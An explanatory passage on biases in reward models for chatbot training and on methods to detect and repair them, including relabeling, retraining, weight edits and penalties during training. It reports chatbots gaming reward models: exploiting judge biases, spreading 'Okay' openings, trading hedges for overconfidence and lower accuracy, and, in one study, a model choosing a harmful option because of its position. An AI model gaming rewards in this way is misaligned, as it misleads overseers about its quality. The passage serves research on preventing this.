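Length and formatting often make an answer better, so it is reasonable to object to treating them as shortcuts. A thorough answer needs more words than a superficial one, and most people find instructions easier to follow as a list. The double-rewriting experiments suggest that some of what looked like length bias came from other differences between long and short answers. The results for the newer reward models in the maths test also show the harm in treating every preference for length as a fault.

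Developers can test whether a particular reward is deserved. For lists, they can start by scoring the same content as a list and as prose, on prompts where a list should help and on prompts where it should not. If the list gains 1.2 points on how-to questions but loses 0.8 on condolence letters, the evaluator's reward depends on whether a list suits the prompt. If the list also gains 1.1 points on condolence letters, the evaluator is rewarding lists whether or not they help. The Skywork model preferred lists only on how-to questions, which is closer to the first pattern. Its preference for bold type on all sorts of prompts is more suspicious, though bold type may help readers on many of them.

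For important cases, the developer can measure whether the format helps people do something. Half of a group could descale a kettle using the list and half using the prose, while the developer records how long they take and which steps they miss. Asking which version they prefer is a weaker test, because an evaluator trained on human preferences may have learned to reward lists from the same kind of judgement.

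A useful format can also add too much to the score. Suppose formatting the answer as a list adds 1.2 points, and telling the user to rinse the kettle adds 0.7. A list that leaves out the rinsing will then beat complete instructions in prose by half a point. The list format is a substantive criterion with too large a weight. A researcher can test for this by putting a mistake in the well-formatted version and checking whether it still scores higher.

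A minority of the annotators in Community Alignment preferred prose to lists, and the strength of the preference varied with age, gender and education. No single reward for lists can suit every reader, but an evaluator's scores should at least change when users state a preference. If the developer adds "please answer in a paragraph" to the prompt and a list still scores higher than a paragraph, the evaluator is rewarding the list against the user's instructions.

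## Correcting preference data and evaluators

A developer who has confirmed a shortcut can correct the preference data, retrain the evaluator on new pairs or edit the evaluator's internal numbers. Each repair also tests the explanation that prompted it. If the named attribute caused the bad verdicts, the repair should change those verdicts and leave most others unchanged.

### Reversing recorded choices

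Movva and colleagues tried to correct the LMArena votes against refusals. They had already used a sparse autoencoder to give each pair a value for the refusal feature. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the pairs with the largest values, up to 1,000, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its scores on other subjects, such as maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

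This supports their explanation, because random changes to the labels would at most have pulled the safety score towards 25%, the result of guessing. The swapped pairs must therefore have taught the model something about refusals. But the repaired model still gets more than half the questions wrong. A model that favoured every refusal would also improve on this test, so a developer should check the repaired model on harmless requests too.

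The same swap changes LMArena's rankings, which use Elo ratings, a single score for each chatbot based on wins and losses. Sixteen of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Who decides that a choice was wrong

Movva and colleagues call these votes "misaligned", which is a value judgement that can't be derived from the statistics. The swapped labels record the opposite of what the voters chose. The feature also measures how clearly one response refuses, not whether it should refuse. A cut-off based on the feature's value could reverse the vote for the darkly comic plane-crash interview along with votes that almost any developer would reverse.

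It seems safer to have people check the selected pairs against the developer's policy on refusals, and drop the pairs they can't agree on. Dropping a pair only loses evidence, but reversing it records a preference that nobody expressed.

Differences in taste may not need reversing. To predict choices in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator their own weight for lists or prose and used the same other weights for everyone. When learned from 16 of an annotator's conversations, the individual weight improved predictions of that person's other choices by about 1.1 points of AUC. They chose formatting because adapting to it carries little risk, whereas adapting to a user's politics could create an echo chamber.

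### Retraining on pairs that contain the shortcut

*RewardExplainer* uses new preference pairs to correct reward models. The researchers compiled six suspected shortcuts from its explanations of 50 of RM-Mistral-7B's verdicts, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's own details. GPT-4o then added a shortcut to the rejected response in ordinary preference pairs, leaving the chosen response unchanged. The researchers discarded pairs in which the chosen response was no longer clearly better and trained the reward models further on the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such shortcuts.

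| Reward model | Before | After ordinary pairs | After pairs with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced 4.6 of FsfairX's 7.6-point gain, so only the other 3 points are evidence that the shortcuts had been identified correctly. For the Skywork model, which started out stronger, the corresponding difference was 0.4 points. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, changed by less than two points in either direction.

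One of the six shortcuts is "credibility through quantified uncertainty". In the researchers' example, a user says that a model's expected accuracy is about 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs, and asks what to expect. The edited answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the prompt. Training against such unfounded figures is reasonable, but "70%, give or take 2 points" also quantifies uncertainty and is a better answer than 70% alone. The new pairs add the attribute only to the losing response, so a reward model could learn to penalise it everywhere. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. Including pairs in which the better response states a justified uncertainty would reduce this risk.

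### Editing the evaluator directly

Editing avoids retraining. Mechanistic reward shaping is the name that *One Bias After Another* gives to its removal of probe directions from the final layer's activations. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the activations alone and change the weights of the reward head:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

Here C is the direction in which the activations vary with the attribute, and λ is the strength of the edit. In the earlier example with two activations, w was (0.2, 0.1), and the average difference between responses with and without lists was (3, 4). If we use that difference as C, then w · C is 1 and C · C is 25. At full strength, the new weights are (0.2, 0.1) − (0.12, 0.16), or (0.08, −0.06). The average scores, previously 1.3 with lists and 0.3 without, both become 0.02. At half strength they become 0.66 and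 0.16, which halves the gap.

Subtracting the same direction from the activations at the same strength gives identical scores. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how they choose the direction, the strength and the attributes to correct.

The strength of the removal matters when a direction also contains useful information, as the confidence directions did in one Skywork model. In the Allen Institute's reward model, removing them at half strength raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing them completely lowered it to 0.10. *One Bias After Another* also tested its length correction on best-of-N sampling, with 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The average size of the correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

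BiasReducer trains a sparse autoencoder in which particular features must track named attributes, such as length or confidence. For each attribute, it chooses the edit strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy too much on ordinary pairs. Given a new dataset, it applies the edits for the attributes that most affect scores there. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, where the better response has the plainer style.

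Liu and colleagues also tried editing along the direction that the autoencoder itself uses to represent each attribute. With one edit per dataset, this gained only 0.5 points on RM-Bench-Hard, compared with 6.2 for C. So, as with probes, a direction that represents an attribute well does not necessarily work well for editing. BiasReducer selects its edits without information about which responses are better, so it can detect that scores depend on length, but not whether longer answers deserve their scores in that dataset.

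In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) introduce CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons throughout a reward model. CIRM finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or words repeated from the prompt. It then fixes each of these neurons at its median value, so its activity is the same for every response. In GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons. GRM was used to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. Among the pairs with different numbers of exclamation marks, the best response had more of them in 61.9% with CIRM, down from 67.6% without it.

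In FsfairX, CIRM changed only 0.085% of the neurons, and the preference for longer responses stayed at about 63%. But a Llama model trained on the edited FsfairX's choices won 51.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 49.7% for one trained on the original FsfairX's choices. The edit barely changed the preferences it was supposed to remove, so removing them can't explain the gain.

### Following a repair through to the chatbot

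Several recent experiments trained a chatbot on the repaired evaluator. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models against RM-Mistral-7B, with and without BiasReducer's edits. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results:

| Chatbot and evaluator | Average words | Sycophancy | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 274 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Trained on the original evaluator | 331 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
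| Trained on the edited evaluator | 285 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 301 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Trained on the original evaluator | 318 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Trained on the edited evaluator | 291 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

The edits did what they were meant to do without lowering quality, at least as this judge measured it.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder repair in *Reward Bias Substitution*, with worse results. They trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting four times. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence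 nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, in which removing one shortcut redirects training towards another correlated with it. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the repair a success.

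Shinoda and colleagues' results may contain a second case. A Gemma model trained on GRM's choices with a length penalty wrote shorter answers than it had before any of this training, but it averaged 0.66 exclamation marks per answer, compared with 0.50 when trained without the penalty. These numbers are small and come from a short benchmark. CIRM avoided the increase but removed only about an eighth of the extra length that training on GRM's choices had added.

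Retraining can fail in a similar way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' choices. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. The reward kept rising, while scores on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell.

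Researchers had a list of 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so, in which a high-scoring reply with none of the habits was preferred to a reply with at least one, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained the chatbot again, its MindEval scores rose and fell as before, and its new bad habits were mostly different from the old ones. The list may well have been right about those 20 habits, but it was far from a complete account of what the chatbot could exploit in the reward model.

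Baldo and colleagues therefore prefer to keep updating the list while the chatbot trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and can add one undesirable habit to the list. A judge checks every new reply, which loses 0.5 points for each listed habit the judge finds. Late in training, the average MindEval score was 3.84 with this method and 3.39 with the original reward model alone. The method can react to a habit only after it appears, and the "Okay" openings kept spreading until a penalty specifically targeted them.

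### Why a benchmark can't confirm a repair

A benchmark scores a fixed set of responses, but a chatbot in training writes new ones. If training includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the probability that the starting model writes response y, and π is the probability after training. Suppose that a repaired reward model still adds 1 point for a confident tone, everything else is equal, and β is 1. A chatbot that starts out sounding confident in half of its answers ends up doing so in 73%. One that starts at 1% ends at only 2.7%. With a much weaker penalty, a β of 0.1, the second chatbot would end at 99.6%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, and so is its benchmark score.

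Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result. They construct four starting models and one repaired reward model, whose results are the same for all four on any test that uses a fixed set of responses, even one that uses each response's true quality. Depending on the starting model, training with this reward model improves the chatbot without shifting another shortcut, improves it but shifts another shortcut, shifts another shortcut without improving it, or makes it worse.

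They also found that a published length correction could look successful without removing length bias. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. But scores can only be compared among answers to the same prompt, and there the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this preference was stronger than any length preference they had before.

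None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. They recommend testing repairs with best-of-N sampling or a short training run from at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Developers should also report the spread of the scores, because halving every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.

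### Biases that don't reach the chatbot

The calculation with β also shows why a real bias in an evaluator may have little effect on a chatbot. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gave a reward model a preference for a certain kind of response whenever a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, the preference measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward model, but only about 0.08 and 0.12 (17% and 23% as strong) in the chatbots trained with it.

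A chatbot trained against a biased AI judge does not always learn to exploit the bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave an AI judge one of four biases, towards certain words, formatting, tone or self-praise, and trained a chatbot against each version on two datasets. The chatbot exploited the bias in six of the eight cases, after widely varying amounts of training. The researchers suspect that in the other two it rarely produced the rewarded behaviour, so training had little to reinforce, and that longer training might have changed the result.

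When a shortcut does carry over, it can spread beyond the training task. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained small models on maths questions with a reward that favoured option A. In one test with a prompt unrelated to maths, the most susceptible model chose a harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when the same text was option B.

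Before repairing an evaluator, a developer can do a short training run to see which of its shortcuts the chatbot picks up. Correcting the other shortcuts would risk side effects for little benefit.
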